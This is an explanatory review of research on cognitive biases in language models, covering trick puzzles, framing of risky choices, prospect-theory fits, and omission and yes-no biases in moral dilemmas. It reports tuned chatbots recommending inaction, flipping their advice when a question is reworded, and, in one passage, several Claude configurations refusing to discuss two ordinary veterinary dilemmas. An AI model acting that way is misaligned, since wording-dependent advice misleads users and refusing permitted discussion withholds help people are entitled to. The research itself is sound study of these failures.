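Model size probably doesn't explain the sudden fall in intuitive errors. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by tuning text-davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two are likely similar in size. Yet text-davinci-003 answered 5% of the journal version's puzzles correctly, while ChatGPT-3.5 answered 59% correctly and GPT-4 96%.

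ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its working in 97% of its puzzle answers, which earlier models almost never did. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told the chatbots to give the shortest possible answer, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, and ChatGPT-3.5's overall accuracy did not change significantly. Without written working, ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 80% on the bat-and-ball puzzles but rose from 56% to 88% on the doubling puzzles, where it had often made mistakes in long calculations.

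The chatbots may also have been trained on many similar puzzles. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% on the cleaner puzzles after two solved examples, and from 12% to 92% on the doubling puzzles after seven. A model can get these right with a shallow rule, such as "take the total time and subtract one". No such rule works for the semantic illusions, so such training is a weaker explanation for ChatGPT-3.5's 74% accuracy on them.

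### Later replications and challenges

If the chatbots had learned shallow rules, they should fail when a puzzle keeps its familiar wording but needs a different solution. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, tested this on five chatbots, including GPT-4. The chatbots solved 99.1% of the bat-and-ball puzzles, but only 1.5% when the prices were replaced with distances along overlapping routes. In 95.9% of the errors, the chatbot had applied the method for the original puzzle.

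The shared stretch makes the problem harder, which could explain some of that drop. Added difficulty can't explain the result for the doubling puzzles, where accuracy fell from 86.8% to 12.5% even though replacing the doubling with a constant daily increase made them easier. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did well on puzzles with changed numbers but averaged only 10% on those with changed principles. The human comparison is limited because it included only five researchers, all from the same laboratory, though they did far better than the models.

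Newer models show a similar weakness when they answer without a reasoning phase. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and 30 near-copies with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the copy, he rides out on Monday, which is three days later, so there is nothing to explain.

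The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the copies, while 100 people got 50.5% and 80.5%. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the copy. So the models had largely stopped making the human error of missing tricks, but instead found tricks where there were none. A low rate of human-like errors is therefore weak evidence of careful reading.

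Biases also don't all follow the same course. On a different set of reasoning tasks, *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most wrong answers were not human-like mistakes. GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of human-like errors, at 21.7% of its answers. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. All three still showed some human-like bias in judging how common certain words are, but they mostly beat people on a four-card logic puzzle.

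Human-like errors can also return when a prompt asks a model to play a person. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) gave models invented profiles that included a level of reflectiveness, then set them eight trick puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tempting wrong answer once in 2,400 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. But Claude Sonnet 5 gave it 17.3% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 gave it 36.2% of the time, close to the rate among people. Switching off Sonnet 5's reasoning phase cut its rate to 2.3%, so it may have been using that phase to work out what the person would say. These rates come from role-play and don't describe how the models answer by default.

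### How far the pattern applies to moral framing

None of the 200 questions was about morality, and the fall in errors is the part of the pattern least likely to carry over to moral choices. The rice cooker question has one correct answer, $80, so a developer can train a model to give it, and the model can check its answer by adding up the prices. Neither version of the disease problem has a correct answer on its own, and an experimenter can detect an inconsistency only by comparing the choices made under both wordings.

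A model can answer trick questions correctly and still be swayed by wording. GPT-4 got 97% of the trick questions right, but in the same year it chose a different program when the wording changed in Talboy and Fuller's small test. Wording also swayed the later GPT-4o in Chandramouli and Gernand's much larger test.

The rise is more likely to carry over, because "saved" and "die" can't lead a model to different choices until it connects those words to the outcomes. But the usual format of the disease problem makes a lack of understanding hard to see. The trick questions allowed atypical answers such as "a lot", whereas in a forced choice between two programs, even a random guess is a valid answer. So a framing gap that grows with size may only mean that the smaller models were guessing.

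Experimenters could reuse the check from the semantic illusions. They could separately ask each model how many people die if 200 of 600 are saved, and compare framing gaps only among models that reliably answer 400.

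## Risk preferences that become more human-like in larger models

Questions about money provide the most direct evidence that models choose more like people as they grow. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 16 classic psychology questions to twelve models. Larger and newer models gave fewer answers that economists would call rational on questions about preferences, but more on questions about probability and evidence. On the preference questions, the fall in rational answers with model size is clear, but the matching rise in human-like answers could be due to chance.

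### Twelve models and sixteen questions

Bini and colleagues chose three models from each of four families to compare each family's large new model with a smaller one of the same generation and with its predecessor.

| Developer | Large new model | Smaller new model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
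| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

These models came out between 2022 and 2024, and all of them are conversational models without a reasoning phase.

Six questions test preferences, meaning what a person wants. One offers a choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and then between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. Many people take the $100 today but would wait the extra day next month. The other ten questions test beliefs, meaning what a person concludes from evidence. One asks which hospital has more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys, one with 45 births a day or one with 15. The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples vary more, but people often overlook the difference in size.

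Every model answered every question 100 times. An answer counted as rational if it fitted the laws of probability and expected utility theory, which ranks options by the value of their final outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. It counted as human-like if it was the irrational answer that most people give, and some answers were neither rational nor human-like.

### Fewer rational preferences, more rational beliefs

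Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the belief questions, newer and larger models became more rational rather than more human-like. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The table gives the average changes across the four families, in percentage points.

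| Comparison | Rational preferences | Human-like preferences | Rational beliefs | Human-like beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From older to newer | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| From smaller to larger | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

Seven of the eight changes are statistically significant. The exception is the 22-point rise in human-like preferences with model size, which has a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 47 points. That interval is probably too narrow, because the 4,750 answers behind it are repeats of only six questions, and the standard correction for such repetition tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few questions.

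The 33-point fall in rational preferences is better supported, but about a third of it reflects a shift to answers that were neither rational nor human-like. Claude 3 Haiku was mostly rational on three preference questions and mostly human-like on the other three. Claude 3 Opus was mostly human-like on four, and its answers to the other two fitted neither pattern. "Less rational" therefore describes the effect of size better than "more human-like".

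The effect of size is also hard to isolate in these comparisons. Only Meta published the sizes of both its new models, and it trained them on similar data. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a distilled version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, meaning Google trained it on the larger model's output. GPT-4o is an odd choice for the smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI has not disclosed its size, and it came out a year after GPT-4 and scores slightly higher on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge.

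The comparison of generations is also partly a comparison of sizes. Bini and colleagues list unofficial estimates that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are five to ten times as large as their predecessors. Only the two Llama models are the same size, and Meta trained the newer one on roughly eight times as much text.

### The same money described as a gain or a loss

One preference question isolates gain-loss framing with a pair of money problems that Binz and Schulz had already given to GPT-3. One problem offers a sure gain of $500 on top of $1,000, and the other a sure loss of $500 out of $2,000. Both sure options leave $1,500, and the gambles offered as alternatives are also equivalent. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss.

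GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, so their framing gap was 100 points. Llama 3 70B took the sure option under both wordings in all 100 runs, so its gap was zero.

GPT-3's gap on this problem was only 10 points. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in tuning as well as size, and Binz and Schulz measured probabilities, while Bini and colleagues counted choices.

A gap of 100 points also exaggerates the human pattern. A model that exactly matched the students in the 1981 disease experiment would take the sure gain 72% of the time and gamble on the loss 78% of the time. If its two answers were independent, it would give the human-like pair in only 0.72 × 0.78 = 56% of runs. So a model that always copies the majority scores as more human-like than one that reproduces the real percentages.

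Each prompt contained both versions, with instructions to treat them separately and to give the choice before a short explanation. A model could therefore have detected that the two versions were equivalent, which makes the perfect reversal more striking. It could also have recognized the problem, because Kahneman and Tversky published both versions together in 1979.

The gamble was always option A and the sure amount always option B, so a model that answered B to everything would look rational. Llama 3 70B did not do this, since it chose A and then B in 93 of 100 runs on the question about delayed payment. Weaker models may have answered B to everything, which would exaggerate the fall in rational answers as models grow.

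It is also unclear whether the result carries over from choices about money to choices about lives. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, which included a disease outbreak scenario, GPT-4o-mini had a larger framing gap than GPT-4o, which is presumably the bigger model.

### Which human habits the large models copied

Only the paired gamble describes identical outcomes as a gain and as a loss. The other five preference questions test different tendencies, which the large models reproduced to varying degrees. The table gives the percentage of human-like answers.

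| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired gamble with equal final payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of winning or losing $5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short drive to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive calculator | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Betting on an urn with a known or an unknown mix of balls | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
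| $100 now or $110 a day later | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

All four models preferred the urn with the known mix, as most people do. But GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted the even bet, which people tend to turn down because of loss aversion. Turning down a single bet doesn't violate invariance, so a high score in that row isn't evidence of a framing effect.

No model matched people on the question that offers a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $5,000 or a certain $5, and then the same choice with losses. People tend to gamble on the win, as lottery players do, and to accept the certain $5 loss, as buyers of insurance do. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were neither rational nor human-like in any run. If the rational answer is the sure option both times, as it is in the paired gamble, then the rational and human patterns both include accepting the $5 loss, so both models must have gambled on the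 loss every time. Their answers seem to extend the human tendency to gamble on losses to a case where people usually take the sure loss.

A task with stock charts gives weaker evidence that larger models are more human-like. Bini and colleagues showed six models the price charts of 1,000 stocks and asked how much of a fixed sum to invest in each. People tend to invest more when the most eye-catching days on a chart were good ones. In all three model families, the larger model was closer to this pattern, although the difference between the two GPT models could be due to chance.

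The smaller models leaned the opposite way from people, however, so some larger models moved toward the human pattern without reaching it. The published coefficients sum to about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus, so only Claude 3 Opus leaned the way people do.

### Why preferences and beliefs might move apart

Bini and colleagues conjecture that larger models may have more human-like preferences because developers increasingly tune them on human feedback, and more accurate beliefs because they have more training data and computing power. The experiment can't test the first conjecture because developers had tuned all twelve models on human feedback, leaving no base model for comparison.

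Memory of textbooks could produce the same split. Most of the 16 questions are famous and appeared in nearly their original wording. Textbooks give the correct answer to belief questions, but most preference questions have no single correct choice, so textbooks report what most people chose. A larger model that remembers more of its training text would then look more rational on beliefs and more human on preferences. This is also only a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why Llama 3 70B gave the same answer to both versions of the famous paired gamble.

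Memory can't explain all of the larger models' advantage on belief questions, because they also did better on new material. Bini and colleagues simulated random series in which each value partly carries over to the next, showed the models charts of them and asked for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash overestimated how much carries over, as people do. Their larger counterparts were nearly right about the next value, but they also overestimated the carryover when they forecast five steps ahead or when the prompt described the process in more detail. Their advantage therefore depended on the task. Similarly, newer chatbots stopped making human-like errors on trick questions but made new errors on edited puzzles.

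### Telling a model to be rational

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases with instructions. They told each model, in one sentence, to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over all twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 on belief questions, though the second increase was only borderline significant. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and had no detectable effect on belief questions. These changes are small, given that a model often gave the human-like answer to a preference question 100% of the time.

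The models also labeled each answer as intuitive or analytical. The rational-investor sentence raised the share of "analytical" labels by 11 percentage points, and answers with that label were more often rational. But the models wrote the label after making the choice, so it may describe the answer rather than how the model reached it.

Longer instructions did no better. On the three questions from prospect theory, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no reliable difference compared with the single sentence. A summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described, cut rational answers by 29 points and raised human-like ones by about 20.

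Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders a model. I think it more likely that describing a bias leads a model to show it. The four-step procedure was also long, but it did not describe how people go wrong, and it did less damage. Bose's result with gpt-oss-120B supports this explanation, because the model showed the framing effect only when the prompt named it.

### How well prospect theory describes models

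Another way to measure human-likeness is to test whether prospect theory, which was built to describe people's choices, also predicts a model's. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles from an earlier experiment on people, repeating each pair 256 times. They told the models not to calculate expected values, then searched for the version of the theory that best fitted each model's choices.

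In the table, a loss aversion of 1 means that a loss weighs as much as an equal gain. The average error is the average difference between the predicted and actual shares choosing the safer gamble. The last column measures how much better the theory predicts than a coin flip, with 0 meaning no better. Wang and colleagues counted a fit as reliable if the average error was at most 20 points and the value in the last column was at least 0.10.

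| Participant | Loss aversion | Average error | Improvement on a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.63 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 33 points | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 16 points | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 5 points | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 26 points | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 16 points | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | 12 points | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | 13 points | 0.23 |

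Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models behave more as prospect theory predicts. The three Qwen2.5 models, which offer the best comparison by size, only partly support this. The largest has the best score in the last column, but the middle one fails both tests, and the smallest has the lowest error of all seven models. Its low error and small improvement on a coin flip suggest that it often chose close to fifty-fifty, which is easy to predict even if the model has no human-like preference.

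Loss aversion had no stable relation to model size. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, apparently the limits that the fitting procedure allowed. Only seven of the 35 pairs involved losses, so there was little data to estimate it from.

Unstable loss aversion doesn't rule out a framing effect in these models, because in problems like the disease problem the effect comes from the curvature of the value curve. Curvature was much more stable than loss aversion. The exponent that sets it was between 0.43 and 0.60 in all seven models, compared with 0.67 in the human comparison group and 0.88 in Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. A lower exponent means a more sharply bent curve and, other things equal, a stronger preference for sure gains and risky losses. In the Qwen2.5 family, the exponent rose with size from 0.43 to 0.50 and 0.60, which brings the larger models closer to people but predicts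 a weaker framing effect. This evidence is weak because the middle model's fit was unreliable and the fitting assumed the same curvature for losses as for gains.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with phrases such as "highly likely", and inferred from each model's choices what probability each phrase represented for that model. A model that satisfies invariance should show the same preferences either way. Mistral 7B's loss aversion moved from 0.57 to values between 0.01 and 2.26, depending on which gambles contained phrases. Qwen2.5 32B's changed less, from 1.21 to values between 0.95 and 2.01.

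But the phrases sometimes matched the percentages poorly. For Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model had treated that phrase as about 46%. Wang and colleagues adjusted the odds in their equations to compensate, but the two descriptions were no longer equivalent, so some of the shift may be a reasonable response to different odds.

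## Omission bias in moral dilemmas compared with human participants

Omission bias, unlike a framing effect, depends on which option requires a person to act. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the main comparison of models with people on this bias. The chatbots it tested preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of them also tended to answer "no" whichever option that answer supported.

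The paper contains four studies. The first three compare chatbots with people, and the last compares three versions of a single model.

### Thirteen moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 problems to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four chatbots: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. Some prompts asked the chatbot to advise a person on the decision, and others asked it to answer as a person would.

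Nine of the problems set self-interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives the examples of saving water in a drought and donating to people in greater need. The chatbots chose the altruistic option more often than people did. Donating is an action, so they were evidently willing to recommend action in some cases.

The other 13 problems were moral dilemmas, in which one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good and the other keeps to the rule. The chatbots usually endorsed inaction in these dilemmas, and did so more than people. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reuses the dilemmas and traces them to a set based on historic events, with subjects including Rwanda, a lifeboat, assisted suicide and the killing of a tyrant.

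A preference for inaction in moral dilemmas may reflect a moral rule rather than omission bias. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that in the standard version, acting produces the better consequences and not acting follows the rule. Someone who declines to push one man off a bridge to save five may dislike acting or may believe that killing is wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers usually add dilemmas in which the greater good requires doing nothing, similar to the swapped outcomes used by Spranca and colleagues.

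Huang lists all 13 of Cheung and colleagues' stories in an action version and six of them, including those about assisted suicide and a ransom demand, in an omission version as well. According to Dolan, the chatbots preferred inaction whether or not the action would have broken a moral rule.

### Telling inaction apart from the word "no"

A second confound remained, because answering "no" to "Do you do it?" also means choosing inaction. A chatbot that says "no" to everything would seem to have a strong omission bias even if it had no preference between acting and not acting.

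Cheung and colleagues addressed this in Study 2 by rewording the questions so that "yes" sometimes supported inaction. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before collecting the data, and used 474 new participants.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the method with an example in which you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. In a variant, the call has not started and you are already sitting with your roommate, so helping means staying where you are. The table adapts these situations and adds a fourth question to complete the set.

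| Version | Situation | Question | "Yes" means | "No" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the meeting | Do you leave the meeting to help? | Act, and help | Don't act, and don't help |
| 2 | In the meeting | Do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | Don't act, and don't help | Act, and help |
| 3 | With the roommate | Do you go to the meeting rather than help? | Act, and don't help | Don't act, and help |
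| 4 | With the roommate | Do you stay with the roommate to help? | Don't act, and help | Act, and don't help |

Each consistent habit leaves its own pattern across the four versions.

| Habit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Always choose the meeting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never act (omission bias) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
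| Always answer "no" (yes-no bias) | No | No | No | No |

An experimenter needs all four versions to tell the habits apart. With only versions 1 and 3, a respondent who never acts and one who always answers "no" would both say "no" twice. With only versions 1 and 2, the respondent who never acts would give the same answers as one who cares more about the meeting.

Real respondents mix these habits, so the measures have to be averages. If $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the shares answering "yes" to each version, the share choosing inaction is

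$$I = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(1-y_1) + y_2 + (1-y_3) + y_4\right]$$

and the share answering "no" is

$$N = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(y_1 + y_2 + y_3 + y_4).$$

$N$ and $I$ are both 50% for a respondent with neither bias. Always answering "no" raises $N$ to 100% and leaves $I$ at 50%, while never acting does the reverse. In an invented example, a model answers "yes" 10%, 60%, 5% and 70% of the time. It chooses inaction in 79% of answers and says "no" in 64%, so it has both biases, and the omission bias is larger. It helps in 54% of cases, so its opinion about helping explains almost none of either bias.

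Omission bias is easier to defend than a bias toward answering "no". Versions 1 and 2 describe the same situation and the same two courses of action, so a respondent whose choice changes between them violates invariance, and nobody has a principled reason to prefer the word "no". Versions 1 and 3 differ in who has to do what, and some moral theories hold that this matters, so a person could have a principled reason to treat acting and not acting differently.

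In Study 2, the chatbots still favored inaction more than people did, so a habit of saying "no" did not fully explain the Study 1 result. Most of the chatbots also leaned toward "no", which could reverse their advice when only the wording of the question changed. Dolan reports that wording influenced people's answers somewhat, but far less than the chatbots'.

GPT-4o was the exception, at least in an earlier preprint of the work, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, where it was the only model that did not tend to answer "no". This study had 490 participants in the preprint and 474 in the published version, so the analysis changed slightly.

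Huang describes the rewording as replacing the whole question with one about the opposite course. In a dilemma about an endowment, respondents say whether they approve in one version and whether they oppose in the other. Some of these wordings are open to objection, because a person with no strong view could honestly answer "no" to both. The human results partly answer this objection, since a question that invited a double "no" should have led people to lean that way too, and they did not.

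### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

For Study 3, also preregistered, Cheung and colleagues used dilemmas that people are more likely to bring to a chatbot than whether to kill a tyrant. They adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The topics included roommates, pregnancy and the family dog. The study had 491 participants.

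404 Media reports these figures for the Reddit scenarios and for questions about helping others:

| Measure | People | The four chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between "yes" and "no" | 4.6 points | 9.8 to 33.7 points, depending on the model |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant acting | About half | About half |
| Chose the altruistic option when it meant not acting | About half | 99.25% |

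If both wordings appear equally often, a difference of 33.7 points between the answers means about 67% "no" and 33% "yes". Changing the wording then shifts how often the model chooses a given course of action by 33.7 points on average, so its answers to the two wordings would recommend opposite actions in at least a third of cases. The minimum is about one in ten for the least biased chatbot and about one in twenty for people.

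The problem with approving and opposing also arises in these scenarios. 404 Media paraphrases the two questions as whether the writer is in the wrong for doing something and for not doing it. If both choices are acceptable, "no" is the right answer to both questions. But the same explanation would apply to the human participants, and the difference between their answers to the two questions was less than half that of the least biased chatbot.

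When helping required action, people and chatbots both chose to help about half the time. When helping required no action, people still helped about half the time, but chatbots helped nearly 100% of the time. A study with only the first version would have found the chatbots human-like. Averaged over the two versions, the chatbots chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and inaction about 75% of the time. Biases toward altruism and inaction of similar strength would produce this pattern, because they cancel out when helping requires action and add up when it doesn't. People's choices were consistent with having neither bias.

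404 Media illustrates the result with a job that you hate but that helps many people, and suggests that the chatbots change their advice when "Do you quit?" becomes "Do you stay?" This example confuses omission bias with yes-no bias. Staying in the job is inaction under either question, so advice that changed with the wording would show yes-no bias. A test for omission bias has to change the situation itself, for instance so that you would have to leave a comfortable job to do the helpful one.

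People showed no clear omission bias in these everyday cases, unlike in the experiments from the 1990s. Those experiments were about causing harm. Declining to help a roommate is milder and may not arouse the same reluctance to cause something bad.

### Llama 3.1 before and after tuning

Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to look for the source of the biases: the base model, the chatbot Meta made from it, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, but the base model and Centaur did not.

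All three models are versions of Llama 3.1, so the obvious difference between them is their training after the base stage. The base model's result would be weak evidence on its own, because a model that often answers at random would also show neither bias. Centaur's result reduces this worry, because its developers trained it to predict people's choices. It should therefore be able to follow a written dilemma, but it still lacked the chatbot's strong biases. Its result also shows that further training doesn't automatically produce these biases. They seem to come from the examples and ratings that developers use to turn a model into a chatbot.

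Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's replies is not enough to catch such biases. One reason may be that a rater usually judges replies to a single prompt. Cautious advice can look sensible when the rater doesn't see the opposite advice the same model would have given to a reworded question.

Study 4 covers one family of models from one developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models behind GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those two models, whose biases could have a different origin. Cheung and colleagues therefore say only that the biases likely arise from tuning. The other evidence on tuning is mixed.

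### What "amplified" means

Cheung and colleagues call the chatbots' biases amplified because they were stronger than people's, whereas a model trained on human text might be expected to show as much omission bias as the people who wrote it. The term best fits the historical dilemmas, where people leaned toward inaction and the chatbots leaned further. It fits the yes-no bias less well because people showed little or none of it. In their summary of the paper's significance, Cheung and colleagues describe the yes-no bias as one that "has not been found in people".

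A model could show a stronger omission bias than people do and still be imitating them. If it always gives the most common human answer, it exaggerates a moderate human tendency, as with the paired money gamble. This may account for part of what Study 1 found.

Majority copying does not explain the everyday dilemmas. In those dilemmas, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it meant acting, so the majority had no general preference for inaction that the chatbots could exaggerate. Copying the majority would have pushed the chatbots toward action in some dilemmas and toward inaction in others. But the chatbots chose the altruistic option almost every time it required no action. Majority copying has the same problem explaining the tendency to say "no".

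Neither the base model nor Centaur showed the biases strongly, which is further evidence that the biases are not simply imitated from human text. The base model had learned from human text but had not yet been tuned as a chatbot, so it should have shown the biases most clearly if they came straight from that text. Centaur should have shown them too, because it had been tuned specifically to behave like experimental participants.

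In these moral dilemmas, chatbot tuning seems to have made Llama 3.1's answers both less like people's and more dependent on how the question was phrased. On the disease problem, by contrast, a model can become more human-like while becoming less consistent.

This matters for a proposal, mentioned by Cheung and colleagues, to use language models in place of human participants in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods, including one that had the model answer as a participant. A researcher who relied on such answers would greatly overestimate people's aversion to acting. The practical harm from chatbots' advice is less certain because, as Maier notes, the studies measured what the chatbots recommend and not whether anyone follows it.

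### Why the four chatbots can't show an effect of size

None of the four studies compares a smaller and a larger model from the same family. The companies behind three of the four chatbots have not published the models' sizes, and the four models also differ in training data and tuning. Study 4 varies the tuning of one model, so it does not show whether a larger Llama would be more or less biased.

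GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o are the closest to a matched pair, since OpenAI made both. GPT-4o was newer and cheaper, and in the preprint it showed no tendency to say "no", unlike GPT-4-turbo. If price is any guide to size, the smaller model did better. But OpenAI also changed the training between them, and a single comparison could go either way by chance.

The small number of dilemmas is a further limit. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize the study for using few model families and only 13 paired dilemmas, all about the conflict between consequences and rules. They consider this too little for reliable estimates of individual models. A rough calculation supports them. If a model always gives the same answer to a given dilemma and chooses inaction in about three-quarters of the 13, the standard error of that share is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 13} \approx 0.12$, so the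 95% interval extends about 24 percentage points in each direction. Repeating the questions would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from which dilemmas the experimenters chose.

The average over several chatbots and three studies still differed clearly from the human average, but ranking the chatbots against one another is much harder. Huang later tested ten newer models on the same stories, with far more answers per story, and the models' response biases did not follow the order of either size or release date.

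## How much of the bias is a response to the words yes and no

A chatbot may answer "no" to "Do you approve of killing the tyrant? Answer yes or no" because it judges the killing wrong, favors the word "no", or favors whichever option comes last. To separate these causes, Huang ran 1.35 million trials using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Eight of the models ran at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations.

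Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues. The main results leave out two dilemmas about a vet, because several Claude configurations refused to discuss them, and use the other 18.

### Separating the opinion from the answer

In each dilemma, one course of action serves the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. Changing "Do you approve?" to "Do you oppose?" swaps the course that "yes" supports. Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that favor the greater good when "yes" supports it, and $p_-$ the share that favor it when "no" does. Huang defines the stance $z$ and the bias $b$ as

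$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = p_+ - p_-.$$

The stance runs from −1 for a model that always follows the rule to +1 for one that always chooses the greater good. The bias runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes".

The published averages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking (Anthropic's name for the reasoning phase) favored the greater good in 8% of answers when that meant saying "yes" ($p_+ = 0.08$) and in 78% when it meant saying "no" ($p_- = 0.78$). Its stance was 0.08 + 0.78 − 1 = −0.14, a slight preference for following rules, and its bias was 0.08 − 0.78 = −0.70. It said "no" in about 85% of answers.

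Those figures average over two versions of the instruction, "Answer yes or no" and "Answer no or yes". Sonnet 4.5's bias was −0.91 in the usual order, with "no" last, and about −0.48 in the reverse order. The average of the two, −0.70, measures the bias toward the word "no", and half the difference, −0.21, measures the bias toward whichever word comes last. In the usual order both biases favor "no", so they add up to −0.91, which means the model said "no" about 95% of the time.

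The position figure is the less certain of the two. Sonnet 4.5 gave no readable "yes" or "no" in 19% of its answers, mostly when "no" came first, and Huang could use only complete sets of answers.

### A bias that appeared only with letters

The word figure still mixes a bias toward the word "no" with a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. Either could lead a model to answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Huang separated the two by having models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no.

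Letters can bias answers too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments. Huang therefore also swapped the letters' meanings and order.

Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no tendency to affirm or reject (+0.04), but it favored the letter B. Its tendency to say "no" therefore looks like a preference for the word rather than a general reluctance to agree, although only 11 dilemmas had enough usable answers for this test.

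OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the reverse. With reasoning off, its total bias on ordinary yes/no questions was −0.08, which could be due to chance. When letters stood for yes and no, it leaned toward the affirmative by +0.42, giving the answer that meant "yes" about 71% of the time, regardless of which letter stood for it or whether the question asked about approving or opposing. The lean was almost the same with the numerals 1 and 2 (+0.38) and with plus and minus signs (+0.39).

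It is unclear why this tendency disappears when Luna answers in plain English words. A pull toward the word "no" might cancel it out. But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna still leaned toward the affirmative verdict (+0.36) and showed no pull toward either word.

The result also depends on how much of the question changes. Replacing "approve" with "oppose" alters one word, whereas Cheung and colleagues reworded the whole question. When Huang also reworded the whole question, Luna's +0.42 fell to +0.13, which could be due to chance, and its total bias on yes/no questions grew from −0.08 to −0.35. Luna therefore looked unbiased on yes/no questions only when a single word was swapped. Sonnet 4.5's total barely moved, from −0.91 to −0.96.

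An earlier version of the study, *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, concluded that no frontier model had a bias toward a verdict as such. That version tested fewer models and did not include Luna, whose result contradicts the conclusion, at least for approve/oppose questions.

### Ratings and free text

If rewording a question changed a model's moral opinion, its ratings should change too. Huang asked the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was, varying the scale, its direction and the wording, and converted the ratings to a range from −1 to +1. A model's rating of the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across wordings, while its ratings of different dilemmas spanned at least 1.35 on this 2-point range.

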